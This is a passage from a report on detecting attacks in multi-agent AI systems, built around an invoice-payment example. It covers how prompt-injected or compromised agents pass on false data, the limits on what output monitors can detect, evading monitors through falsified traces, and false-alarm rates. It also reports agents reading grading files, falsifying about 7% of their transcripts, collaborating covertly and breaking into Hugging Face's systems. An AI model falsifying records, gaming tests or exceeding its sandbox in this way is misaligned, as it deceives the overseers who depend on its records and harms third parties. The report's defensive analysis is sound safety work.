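| One compromised specialist | 3.91 | 0.18 | 58.0% |
| Several specialists working together | 1.47 | 0.30 | 68.7% |
| False information in shared context | 1.64 | 0.33 | 70.7% |
| Delayed or persistent attack | 1.49 | 0.49 | 60.4% |

A single compromised specialist had the highest amplification, attacks on shared context succeeded most often, and delayed or persistent attacks had the greatest impact. Amplification is therefore a poor way to rank attacks by danger. An attack on several agents starts with more local harm, which lowers its amplification ratio even if the total harm is greater.

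The most damaging single-specialist attack made the risk agent understate a risk. Without a defence, it succeeded in 88% of cases, with an amplification of 4.62. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to later agents treating the risk rating as evidence for their own decisions. The invoice company's risk agent is in a similar position, since a false "low risk" rating can lead straight to a payment.

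The researchers also tested IntegrityGuard, a language model that reads a specialist's assigned task, tool calls and final answer before the answer goes any further. It blocks the answer if the specialist worked on the wrong account, contradicted its own tool results or followed a planted instruction. It could therefore catch attack B if the agent changed the account number, but not if the register was wrong.

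IntegrityGuard prevented many attacks but also blocked a lot of legitimate work.

| Attack | Success with IntegrityGuard | Clean requests wrongly blocked | Extra token cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One compromised specialist | 25.3% | 32.7% | 80% |
| Several specialists working together | 12.0% | 40.0% | 51% |
| False information in shared context | 4.7% | 32.7% | 15% |
| Delayed or persistent attack | 8.2% | 11.9% | 19% |

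IntegrityGuard was much less effective against the false risk rating, which still succeeded in 50% of cases. A rating involves judgement, so it may not clearly contradict any tool result. Without a defence, the system wrongly blocked no more than 3% of clean requests. Average running time fell with IntegrityGuard, probably because blocked runs ended early.

IntegrityGuard also reduced amplification, but amplification can fall without any drop in global harm. In a test where a specialist reported a false stock price, amplification fell from 3.44 to 1.52 while global harm stayed at 0.55. The ratio of global to local harm fell only because local harm rose from 0.16 to 0.36. Anyone using this measure should look at both totals as well as the ratio.

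HARP shows that the damage from a false result depends heavily on which agents use it. It didn't compromise the router, so its results can't show whether anomalous routing spreads further than tainted data. The tests were also limited to agents running on GPT-4o mini in a simulated financial system with simulated tools.

The table compares the two attacks in the invoice system.

| | Anomalous routing | Tainted data |
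|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The hand-offs, the instructions in them and the details of the task | The result, the tool calls behind it and outside records |
| Reference needed | Permitted routes, rules about order or a judgement of what the task requires | The right value from an independent source or a repeated calculation; a judgement may have neither |
| Typical miss | An unnecessary but permitted stop, or altered instructions on a normal route | A plausible value from a trusted agent, especially if its own source is wrong |
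| Reach | Potentially every later step, and later tasks if the cause stays in memory | Every agent that relies on the value, and later tasks if the system stores it |

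## What can output monitoring not detect?

Output monitoring can't detect an attack if the outputs look the same as they would after a clean run. Most attacks leave some trace in the outputs, but probability theory limits how reliably a monitor can detect an attack from a slight trace. This limit is the same for every monitor that has the same evidence, whether it is a simple rule or a strong language model.

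### The limit and its proof

Let X be everything the monitor can observe about a run, such as one reply. Let P(x) be the probability of observing x in a clean run and Q(x) the probability of observing it in an attacked run. The total variation distance between the two is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |Q(x) − P(x)|

where the sum covers every possible observation. The distance is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 if no observation can occur in both kinds of run. Kontorovich (2024), in *On the tensorization of the variational distance*, also uses an equivalent form, the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of observations.

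The limit is

true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ TV(P, Q)

To prove it, let a(x) be the probability that the monitor raises an alarm when it observes x. This is 0 or 1 for a fixed rule, but it can lie in between for a language model that doesn't always give the same answer. The true-positive rate is the average of a(x) over attacked runs, and the false-positive rate is its average over clean runs. Their difference is therefore

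Σ a(x) Q(x) − Σ a(x) P(x) = Σ a(x) [Q(x) − P(x)]

This sum is largest when a(x) is 1 wherever Q(x) is greater than P(x) and 0 everywhere else. It then equals the sum of the positive differences. Because P and Q each add up to 1, the positive and negative differences cancel out, so the positive ones add up to half of the total absolute difference. That half is the total variation distance. Hu and Wang (2026) state this bound in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* for monitors that check one message or step at a time.

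Suppose the supplier-record agent's clean and attacked replies differ visibly only in how often they include a note that the supplier's record changed recently. The note appears in 2% of clean replies and 7% of attacked ones. Smirnov (2026) notes in *TV between Bernoulli products, up to constants* that for a single yes/no feature, the total variation distance is the difference between the two rates, which is 0.05 here. So no monitor's true-positive rate can exceed its false-positive rate by more than 5 percentage points. A monitor that flags every reply with the note catches 7% of attacks and flags 2% of clean replies. One that catches 90% of attacks has to flag at least 85% of clean replies.

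The AUROC also can't exceed about 0.55, because the gap between the true positive and false positive rates is at most 0.05 at every threshold. If half the replies come from attacked runs, the best possible monitor classifies a share of (1 + TV)/2 of all replies correctly, a formula that Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026) use in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*. Here that is 52.5%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

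### Better models and wider views

A company cannot raise the limit by replacing its classifier with a stronger model, giving the model more time to reason or having several models vote, because the decision still depends only on X. The best rule in the proof already uses the exact probability of every observation in clean and attacked runs. A stronger model can still get closer to the limit, which is worthwhile if the current monitor falls well short of it.

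The probabilities have to reflect only the information available to the monitor. If Northgate is a new supplier, a monitor without access to the register should assign the same probability to an account ending in 7731 as to one ending in 2094, so the number adds nothing to the distance. A monitor with the right number stored could reject 2094 immediately, but it would be using that number as extra evidence.

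Extra evidence can raise the limit on what a monitor can detect but can't lower it, since the monitor can always ignore it. The general result is the data processing inequality. In Kontorovich's version, applying the same processing to two distributions can't increase the distance between them. Summarising a trace, selecting a few fields and counting messages are all forms of processing, so they can remove evidence but can't add any.

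Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, cite measurements from a company that repeatedly checks public web addresses. The content of 298 pages changed between checks, but 294 of them kept the same length in bytes. A monitor that recorded only the lengths would have missed those 294 changes, and no later analysis of the lengths could have revealed them.

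Seeing more of the system raises the best performance a monitor could achieve, but a particular monitor may not use the extra information well. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the practical benefit on 220 failed runs from three agent systems. They asked a language-model agent to name the component responsible for each failure and the step at which failure became inevitable.

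| Information | Correct component | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full trace, with inputs and system configuration | 66% | 30% |

Letting the agent rerun parts of the task raised its accuracy on steps to 33%. The inputs matter because an agent's odd reply may be a reasonable response to a bad instruction. Chen and colleagues judged that developers couldn't reliably identify the cause of at least 21% of the 184 failures in an earlier collection that recorded only outputs.

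These figures measure diagnosis, which is easier than detection in one respect, because the agent already knew that each run had failed. It also had the correct answer to each task. Even with a full trace, it named the wrong step about 70% of the time.

### Small differences across many messages

A weak clue becomes more useful if it recurs. Suppose the note about a recent change appears independently in 2% of a clean agent's replies and 7% of a compromised agent's. The best rule is to count the notes and raise an alarm when the count reaches a threshold.

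| Replies observed | Notes needed for an alarm | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7.0% | 2.0% | 5.0 points |
| 10 | 1 | 51.6% | 18.3% | 33.3 points |
| 50 | 3 | 68.9% | 7.8% | 61.1 points |
| 100 | 5 | 83.7% | 5.1% | 78.6 points |

Avital and colleagues give a formula for how quickly such evidence builds up. If a feature has probability *p* in clean messages and *q* in attacked ones, the distance after *n* independent messages is, up to a constant factor, the smallest of

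1,  n|p − q|  and  √n |p − q| / √((p + q)(2 − p − q))

The distance therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of messages at first, and later in proportion to the square root of that number. At rates of 2% and 7%, the shift happens at about six messages.

The monitor needs a sensible threshold for raising an alarm. If it raised one whenever any of the 100 replies contained the note, it would catch 99.9% of compromised agents but also flag 86.7% of clean ones. That is a difference of 13 percentage points, compared with 79 for the rule that requires five notes.

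Counting suspicious replies helps detect an agent that stays compromised, but it is little help against a single false account number, which produces only one suspicious reply. Even when the compromise lasts, the company may have paid many invoices by the time it has seen 100 replies.

The calculation also requires the messages to be independent. If the agent copies the same note into every reply, 100 replies contain no more evidence than one, and the difference stays at 5 points. If independent messages each have a distance of 0, their combined distance is also 0, because Kontorovich's upper bound on the combined distance is the sum of the separate distances.

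Dependence between messages can also provide evidence that no single message contains. Suppose the company has only two suppliers, Northgate and Eastfield, which send equal numbers of invoices. A faulty orchestrator looks up the right supplier but always pays the other one.

| Supplier looked up | Supplier paid | Share of clean runs | Share of faulty runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northgate | Northgate | 50% | 0% |
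| Eastfield | Eastfield | 50% | 0% |
| Northgate | Eastfield | 0% | 50% |
| Eastfield | Northgate | 0% | 50% |

Each supplier appears in half the lookups and half the payments, in both normal and faulty runs. The distance between the two kinds of run is therefore 0 for either message alone, and better analysis of separate messages cannot reveal a fault. The distance is 1 for the two messages together, so a monitor that compares them can detect every fault without a false alarm.

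### Four views of the invoice system

The table shows how the limit applies to attacks A and B. "Visible" means the evidence differs between clean and attacked runs, though a monitor may still miss the difference.

| View | A: supplier check skipped | A: detour to the converter | B: agent changes the number | B: register is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Not visible | Not visible | Not visible | Not visible |
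| Single message | Not visible | Visible if the message shows both the recipient and the currency | Not visible | Not visible |
| Whole trace | Visible | Visible | Visible if the trace includes the lookup | Not visible |
| Trace plus an independent record | Visible | Visible | Visible | Visible |

The orchestrator reports that it has paid invoice 1187 in every case, so the distance between final answers is 0. Tests of the final result can also miss differences in how an agent reached it. In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent on 77 tasks with three models, three times each, and recorded its activity from outside. Among the tasks where all three runs passed the tests, the agent did something unrelated to the task in 18% of cases, read the grading files in 7%, and reached the result without using the guidance that developers had supplied in 17%.

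In one of these runs, the agent had to find invented references in a bibliography. Its guidance told it to look up each reference in online databases, but none of these lookups succeeded. The agent chose three references mainly because their identifiers looked odd, and it passed all nine tests. Similarly, the invoice system could pay the right account after a failed supplier check, and its final answer would not show the failure.

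A single message does not show that a check was skipped. If the orchestrator skips the supplier check, the risk agent still receives a supplier, an amount and an account in the usual form. The detour is easier to notice, because one message can show that the orchestrator sent an invoice in pounds to the currency converter. In attack B, the supplier-record agent's reply looks normal.

A monitor that sees the whole trace can detect a skipped check as a gap in the sequence. If 2% of clean runs skip the check for a valid reason and every attacked run skips it, this feature alone gives a distance of 0.98 between clean and attacked runs. For attack B, the trace helps only if the agent's reply differs from the recorded lookup. If the trace leaves out the text of messages, the monitor also misses altered instructions sent along a normal route.

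Adding an independent record to the trace, in this case the bank's confirmation, covers both versions of attack B. Suppose the bank's record matches the number in 97% of clean payments, with misspelt names causing the mismatches, and never matches in attacked ones. The distance between clean and attacked payments is then 0.97, although the share of alarms that are correct still depends on how common attacks are. The distance falls to 0 if the bank's record has the same false number as the register.

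### Who writes the trace?

A trace supports these conclusions only if it is accurate. A compromised orchestrator that writes the trace can record a supplier check that never happened. If it writes exactly what a clean run would have produced, the distance is 0, however detailed the trace is. A monitor that receives only the orchestrator's summary has the same problem. He et al. assume that the monitor and the software running the agents are uncompromised. To justify that assumption, a company has to capture the records outside the orchestrator's control.

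*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to review the source code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Tamper-evident logs don't solve this problem, because they reveal only changes made after a record is written. The researchers made one program leave a model's reply out of its record in 14 runs and insert a made-up sentence in another 14. The program's own tamper check passed all 28 records.

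Records can also be incomplete without any attack. SWE-agent, a widely used coding program, left tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 ordinary runs. For example, when the model requested several calls at once, the program rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection.

Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second record. Dai and colleagues made one subtle change to each of 115 records and asked readers whether each original and each altered copy was genuine. The human result is the majority verdict of three people.

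| Reader | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 44 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | 43 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 29 points |
| People | 37% | 10% | 27 points |

These differences are minimum estimates of the total variation distance, so a better reader might find larger ones. Omissions seem especially hard to spot. In a separate test, Claude and DeepSeek called the record unfaithful in 15 of 28 judgements when a reply was missing and in 16 of 27 when the record was faithful.

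The researchers then kept a second record outside the agent software. It logged all traffic with the model, every program that started and every file that changed. Ordinary software compared the two records, looking for missing entries and invented ones. Bühler and colleagues point out that untrusted text can influence a language-model monitor that reads it, which is another reason to use ordinary software for the comparison.

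In a test with all the rules fixed beforehand, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of 84 unaltered records. It correctly flagged 15 of those 84 for tool calls that SWE-agent had left out. In another test, it found 109 of 115 alterations, but the false-alarm rate is less certain. The original rules flagged 37 of 115 clean records, and the researchers reduced this to one by adding exceptions after reading the records. All the runs were short coding tasks, so the method still needs testing on hand-offs between business agents.

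A second record can also miss a change made before the data reaches it. In 11 runs, the agent software changed a failed test result to a pass before the model received it, so the log of model traffic contained the same false result as the software's own record. Only the log of programs showed the change, because it had recorded the failure directly. The invoice company should record the register's reply at the register, before the orchestrator or any other agent can alter it.

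Ghanem and Al-Bander grade records by who could still falsify them without detection.

| Grade | Type of record | Who could still falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account | The agent, the operator or the provider |
| 1 | A log under the provider's control | The operator or the provider |
| 2 | Signed entries that an outside party has witnessed | The provider, by inventing an entry before signing it |
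| 3 | Entries from hardware that certifies which code ran | Someone who has compromised that hardware |

An orchestrator's summary of its own run gets a grade of 0, even if every sub-agent is honest. But a record with a high grade can still be incomplete. In the web-page measurements, the company excluded 82 addresses because its tool might have read only part of the content. For 74 of them, the tool had stopped at exactly its maximum size. A signature on such a record would be valid even though the record covered only the first part of the page.

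Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each record to state whether the observation finished, what it was meant to cover and what it left out. The invoice company could then tell whether no calls were made to the converter or the trace never recorded calls to outside agents.

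## How useful are the alarms in a working system?

A monitor that does well in a test can still raise mostly false alarms at work, because real attacks are far rarer than test attacks. Suppose the invoice company handles 10,000 runs a day, of which two are compromised, and its monitor has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%. On an average day it raises

2 × 0.90 = 1.8 true alarms

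9,998 × 0.02 ≈ 200 false alarms

Only 0.9% of the alarms are right. On a test set in which half the runs were attacked, the same monitor would have 98% precision and an F1 of 0.94, about the same as AcMAS's published scores.

In general, if a share π of all runs is compromised,

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Catching more attacks barely helps. A monitor that caught both compromised runs every day would still be right only 1% of the time. For half the alarms to be right, false alarms would have to fall to 1.8 a day, which means a false-positive rate of 1.8/9,998, or 0.018%. That is one clean run in about 5,550.

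Few published tests are large enough to show that a monitor's false-alarm rate is below 0.018%. In a test with 100 clean runs, a single false alarm gives a rate of 1%, about 55 times that limit. To be 95% confident that the rate is below the limit, the company would need about 16,600 clean runs without a false alarm.

Checking each hand-off separately makes the problem worse. If every check has a 2% false-positive rate and the errors are independent, the chance that a clean run with eight hand-offs raises at least one alarm is

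1 − 0.98⁸ ≈ 0.149

so about 15% of clean runs would raise an alarm. To keep the rate for whole runs at 2%, each check would need a rate of about 0.25%. Errors often share a cause, such as a bad scan that confuses several checks at once. The share of affected runs is then lower than 15%, though it can't fall below 2%.

### Fewer false alarms

If each alarm takes ten minutes to investigate, 202 alarms take about 34 hours of staff time a day. The company could limit the monitor to payments where attacks are more likely, such as those to new or changed accounts. If there are 200 of these a day and they include both compromised runs, the monitor would raise about 4 false alarms and 1.8 true ones, so 31% of its alarms would be true. But it would miss attacks that leave the account unchanged, such as the detour to the converter.

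Another option is a second check on the runs the monitor flags. In the earlier example, the bank's record did not match 3% of clean payments and every payment to a false account. If the 3% rate also holds for the 200 clean runs flagged each day, about 6 false alarms a day remain. The table compares the options.

| Monitoring | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
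| One check per run | 1.8 | 200 | 0.9% |
| Eight separate checks per run | About 1.8 | 1,490 | 0.1% |
| One check, then the bank's record | 1.8 | 6 | 23% |
| One check, new and changed accounts only | 1.8 | 4 | 31% |
| One check with a false-positive rate of 0.018% | 1.8 | 1.8 | 50% |

The 3% figure may be too optimistic for flagged runs because they aren't typical clean runs. For example, a supplier that has just changed its name and bank could trigger the monitor and also fail to match the bank's record. A language model that only rereads the same trace may also repeat the original mistake.

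*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) tested a detector with two stages. The first stage learns from clean logs to compress and reconstruct both the text the agents write and features of the run, such as its duration and the number of tokens and tool calls. It raises an alarm when it reconstructs a run badly. In the second stage, a language-model agent rereads the log of each flagged run and assigns it a type of failure or marks it as benign.

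The first stage had an average false-positive rate of 26.7%, and the second stage cut that rate by about 60%. At the invoice company, the first stage alone would flag about 2,670 clean runs a day, and the second would reduce that to about 1,070. If the same 60% cut applied to the company's own monitor, it would raise 80 false alarms a day, and about 2% of its alarms would be correct.

### Why benchmark scores may not carry over

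These calculations assume that a monitor's error rates stay the same when it moves from a test to real work. One much-quoted figure suggests that they can be much higher in real work. Zavrak correctly quotes a false-positive rate of 66.7% from a study of OpenTelemetry traces, *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (Del Rosario, 2025), but that rate comes from only 15 benign traces.

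Del Rosario trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on 80,851 security examples, then asked it to label 30 traces as benign, suspicious or malicious.

| Actual type | Labelled benign | Labelled suspicious | Labelled malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Malicious | 0 | 6 | 9 |

The 66.7% false-positive rate counts only the label "malicious" as an alarm. On that count, the true-positive rate was 60%, so the model was slightly more likely to raise an alarm about a benign trace than a malicious one. If "suspicious" also counts, the model flagged every trace. With only 15 benign traces, the underlying false-positive rate could plausibly be from about 42% to 85%, but any rate in that range is poor.

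Del Rosario blames the training data, an estimated 90% of which concerned attacks. It included so few ordinary workflows that the model flagged almost any series of steps as a threat. The model labeled a routine sequence of querying a database, creating a PDF and emailing the report "data exfiltration". It would probably also have flagged an invoice system that reads a document, looks up an account and sends money. Rewording the model's instructions didn't solve the problem.

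The same training raised the model's score on a multiple-choice security test from 43% to 74%. A company choosing a monitor by this score would have seen the improvement but not the false alarms.

Other benchmarks also contain too little ordinary work. Zavrak's main dataset has fewer than eight clean sessions per task, and 86% of its sessions are attacked. So few clean sessions can't include many of the odd but legitimate events at a real company, such as duplicate invoices, failed lookups and supplier mergers. Random splits that put the same task in both training and testing can inflate the scores further.

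A detector can also learn a shortcut, a feature that separates attacked from clean runs in the benchmark but has little to do with attacks. Hu and Wang found one in R-Judge, a benchmark for recognising safety risks in records of agents' behaviour. A classifier that used only the length of each record reached an AUROC of 0.940, almost as high as that of a classifier that used the full records. When they matched the attacked records to the clean ones in length, the length-only classifier did no better than chance.

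In the invoice system, such a classifier might detect a skipped supplier check, because the run is two hand-offs shorter. It would not detect attack B, because the run has its usual eight hand-offs and the false account number has the right number of digits.

A benchmark's attacks can also contain unrepresentative clues. Hu and Wang tested the neural detector supplied with AgentDojo on attacks spread over several messages. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.84 when the individual messages contained suspicious traces, but fell to about 0.50, which is chance level, when they looked like ordinary tool output. The total variation bound predicts this result for a monitor that judges each message alone. Joining the messages into one long text didn't help the detector. A method that examined how the messages fitted together reached an AUROC of 1.000, so the messages did contain enough evidence to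 detect the attacks.

Before buying a monitor, companies can check whether its benchmark can be solved by shortcuts. If a classifier that uses only the length, date or number of tool calls does well, a more elaborate monitor's high score is weak evidence that it can detect anomalous routing or tainted data.

They can also run a monitor on their own traffic for a few weeks without acting on its alarms. Because almost every run is clean, the share of runs that raise an alarm is very close to the false-positive rate. In the invoice example, 202 alarms in 10,000 runs would give an estimate of 2.02%, without anyone having to label the runs. The true-positive rate is much harder to measure this way because real attacks are so rare, so the company still has to stage attacks of its own.

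### Finding the source after an alarm

When an alarm is right, someone still has to find the agent that caused the problem and the step where it began. The agent is usually easier to identify. In Chen and colleagues' test, a language-model agent given the full trace named the right component more than twice as often as the right step.

Special training can improve on this, at least for synthetic errors. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took correct records of single agents at work and introduced an error at a known step. The errors were faulty reasoning, a call to the wrong tool, repetition, or carrying on after the task was over, and none came from an attacker. A language model then continued most of these runs from the altered step. This produced 31,742 faulty records, each paired with its correct original.

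TrajAD is a 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs to detect faulty records and locate the first error in each. Liu, Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it gave the exact step and its description roughly matched the actual error. They added the second condition because models could score about 71.5% on the step alone, often without correctly identifying the error.

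| Model | F1 for detection | Correct step and error |
|---|---|---|
| TrajAD | 81.8% | 53.8% |
| Best untrained model on each measure | 70.4% | 9.1% |
| TrajAD trained without household tasks, tested on them | 83.1% | 38.3% |
| TrajAD trained with household tasks, tested on them | 83.8% | 52.5% |

The last two rows show that TrajAD detected faults in a new kind of task almost as well as in a familiar one, but was much worse at locating them. An invoice company that used it without further training might therefore get reasonable alarms but unreliable information about where the fault occurred. The untrained models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, so their low scores are weak evidence of what the strongest current models could do.

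TrajAD was designed to let an agent go back to the point just before the error and try again, so placing the error too late is worse than placing it too early. Suppose the false account number enters at step 4. If TrajAD places the error at step 3, the system repeats a little unnecessary work, but if it places the error at step 5, the system keeps the false number and sends it to the risk agent again.

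LumiMAS tries to identify the agent where a failure began, rather than the step. A second language-model agent reads the flagged log and the suspected type of failure, then names the first agent that behaved abnormally and explains how the problem spread. Solomon and colleagues report that it traced attacks more accurately than language-model judges did, but was slightly less accurate for bias and hallucination. Their main results show accuracy in a chart without giving the percentages, so it's hard to say how often an investigator could rely on the answer.

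LumiMAS's classifier tended to mislabel attacks as hallucinations, because an agent misled by an attacker can write much the same thing as an agent that has made something up. A company that relied on the label might correct the agent's answer without looking for the attacker.

An alarm may locate an error accurately without revealing its cause. If the supplier register is wrong, an alarm that points to step 4 and the supplier-record agent is correct, but the agent has only passed on the register's error. If another agent's misleading description affected the orchestrator's plan, the source of the error may not appear in the trace.

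In the invoice example, false alarms will also cause an attribution tool that always names an agent to name an honest one about 200 times a day. If these errors are spread evenly over the orchestrator and its five sub-agents, each is wrongly named about 33 times. Each agent's count would vary by around 6 from day to day, so one or two correct attributions wouldn't stand out. Attribution is much more useful after a second check has removed most of the false alarms.

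### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents' cybersecurity skills and had meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. The case differs from attacks A and B because no outsider had compromised the agents and OpenAI hadn't given them an orchestrator. It is still the best-documented example of agents making unintended hand-offs and monitors raising alarms about some of the results.

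About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board between July 8 and July 13, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, conducted the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. One agent did much of an orchestrator's job, sending roughly 10% of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with that agent.

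A graph of permitted hand-offs would have had no arrows between these agents, so every message between them would have broken the rules. But the board was on a shared service that the agents used to install software, so a monitor that read only official messages between agents would have had nothing to check.

The investigators received a copy of the main board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. These records were incomplete because the agents also used smaller boards, and METR had to reconstruct the times of many events. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

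METR also found that agents had falsified about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says in its August 2026 technical report that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors ultimately read. Both statements could be true if the monitors use a different record from the transcripts, but an investigator would need that second record to know which transcript entries to trust.

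OpenAI's report also gives the sequence of warnings.

| Date in 2026 | What people or monitors noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet against the rules | The report describes no immediate response |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alarm about unusual network activity, and responders traced it to an evaluation whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
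| July 5 | An alarm followed the failure of the shared service, and responders found that someone had changed it without authorisation | OpenAI took the service offline and fixed known weaknesses, and evaluations resumed on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that an intruder had broken into its systems | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer concerned about its own data |
| July 19, 12:03 UTC | The security tool raised an alarm about unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 |
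| July 20 | OpenAI found evidence that linked its agents to the break-in | It informed Hugging Face and blocked the evaluation |

The June alarm came two weeks before the break-in, which lasted from July 11 to July 13. The last alarm, which led to the runs being stopped, came six days after the break-in ended. In the five and a half hours between that alarm and the first attempt to stop the runs, the agents gained further access to OpenAI's own systems.

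A benchmark would count the June alarm as a success because the tool flagged a real problem, but a true-positive rate doesn't measure whether people understand an alarm or act on it. The responders found the message board but didn't treat it as a reason to stop. OpenAI says the board's significance wasn't apparent at the time to the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

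Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real signals from everyday noise in its security data, and it found the intrusion by connecting several weak signals, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company's AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events to rebuild the timeline, according to SecurityBrief UK.

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of models' reasoning and actions during training and testing. The monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something concerning, and the most serious alarms page someone at any hour. If the people on call can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. This reverses the default from June, when the run continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it.

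A rule like this works only if false alarms are rare. The invoice company would get 202 a day, or about one every seven minutes, and investigating each for half an hour would take 101 hours of work a day. The company would have to reserve the rule for a small class of serious alarms.

OpenAI claims its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, given how openly the agents discussed their plans, but OpenAI made the assessment itself, after it knew what to look for. It doesn't say how many false alarms the same monitoring would have raised during those weeks.

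The incident also supports concentrating on riskier runs. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that worked for longer were also more likely to join. A monitor could have applied stricter checks to agents that had spent a long time on a task without making progress.

### Blocking an action or reviewing it later

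A monitor can check an action before it happens, which delays the action but allows the monitor to block it. It can also examine the run afterwards without delaying it, but by then it can't prevent the actions already taken.

| | Blocking beforehand | Reviewing afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Every checked action waits | The run isn't delayed, but an attack can continue until someone reviews it |
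| Evidence | The trace so far | The whole trace and anything learned later |
| Cost of a false alarm | A legitimate task waits or fails, and someone may have to investigate | Someone has to investigate |
| Irreversible actions | Can prevent them | Can only stop them from happening again |

A monitor that blocks has to be fast, because the run waits for each decision. LumiMAS's first stage averaged 0.057 seconds per decision, while the fastest language-model check in the same comparison took 8.4 seconds. If the invoice company ran a check that slow before each of eight hand-offs, it would add more than a minute to every run. That delay is acceptable when processing an invoice but not when a customer is waiting for an answer. Some monitors can't block at all in their current form. Zavrak's detector, for example, needs the complete session before it can build its graph.

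OpenAI uses a mixed approach in Codex, its coding product. In a mode called auto-review, a second model checks only the tool calls that need elevated permissions, then blocks a risky one or asks the user to confirm it. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the incident's runs that OpenAI examined. The original runs were evaluations that OpenAI had deliberately run with fewer safeguards and without auto-review. Again, OpenAI gives no false-positive rate.

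Blocking can be worthwhile even when under 1% of alarms are right. Suppose each compromised run would lose £4,200, and the bank can recover half of that if the company reports the payment the next day. Staff investigate the same 202 alarms either way. Compared with later review, blocking saves an extra

1.8 × £2,100 = £3,780

a day, and it delays about 200 legitimate payments. It is the better choice if each delay costs less than about £19. Holding an invoice that isn't due until next week costs almost nothing, so the company should probably block. Holding a payment that a supplier needs before it will release urgent goods could cost far more.

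Whether a monitor is worth using depends heavily on its false-positive rate. Hu and Wang set the monitors in their blocking tests to flag 5% of clean runs, a common choice in research. At the invoice company, that rate would delay 500 legitimate payments a day. A monitor with the same true-positive rate would then be worth using only if each delay cost less than about £8.

The company doesn't have to block at every step. If the orchestrator skips the supplier check, the system can return to step 2 and look up the account any time before it pays. The payment at step 7 is difficult to reverse, so the strictest check belongs just before it. Sending an invoice to the converter is irreversible, because the company can't take back what an outsider has read, so it has to check the invoice's currency before sending it. The remaining steps can go ahead while slower monitors read the trace.

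Later review is still necessary because the monitor misses one compromised run every five days on average. Some of the best evidence about those runs appears only after the payment goes out. For example, Northgate may write a month later to ask why nobody has paid invoice 1187, and the company can then search its stored traces for every other payment to the account ending in 2094.
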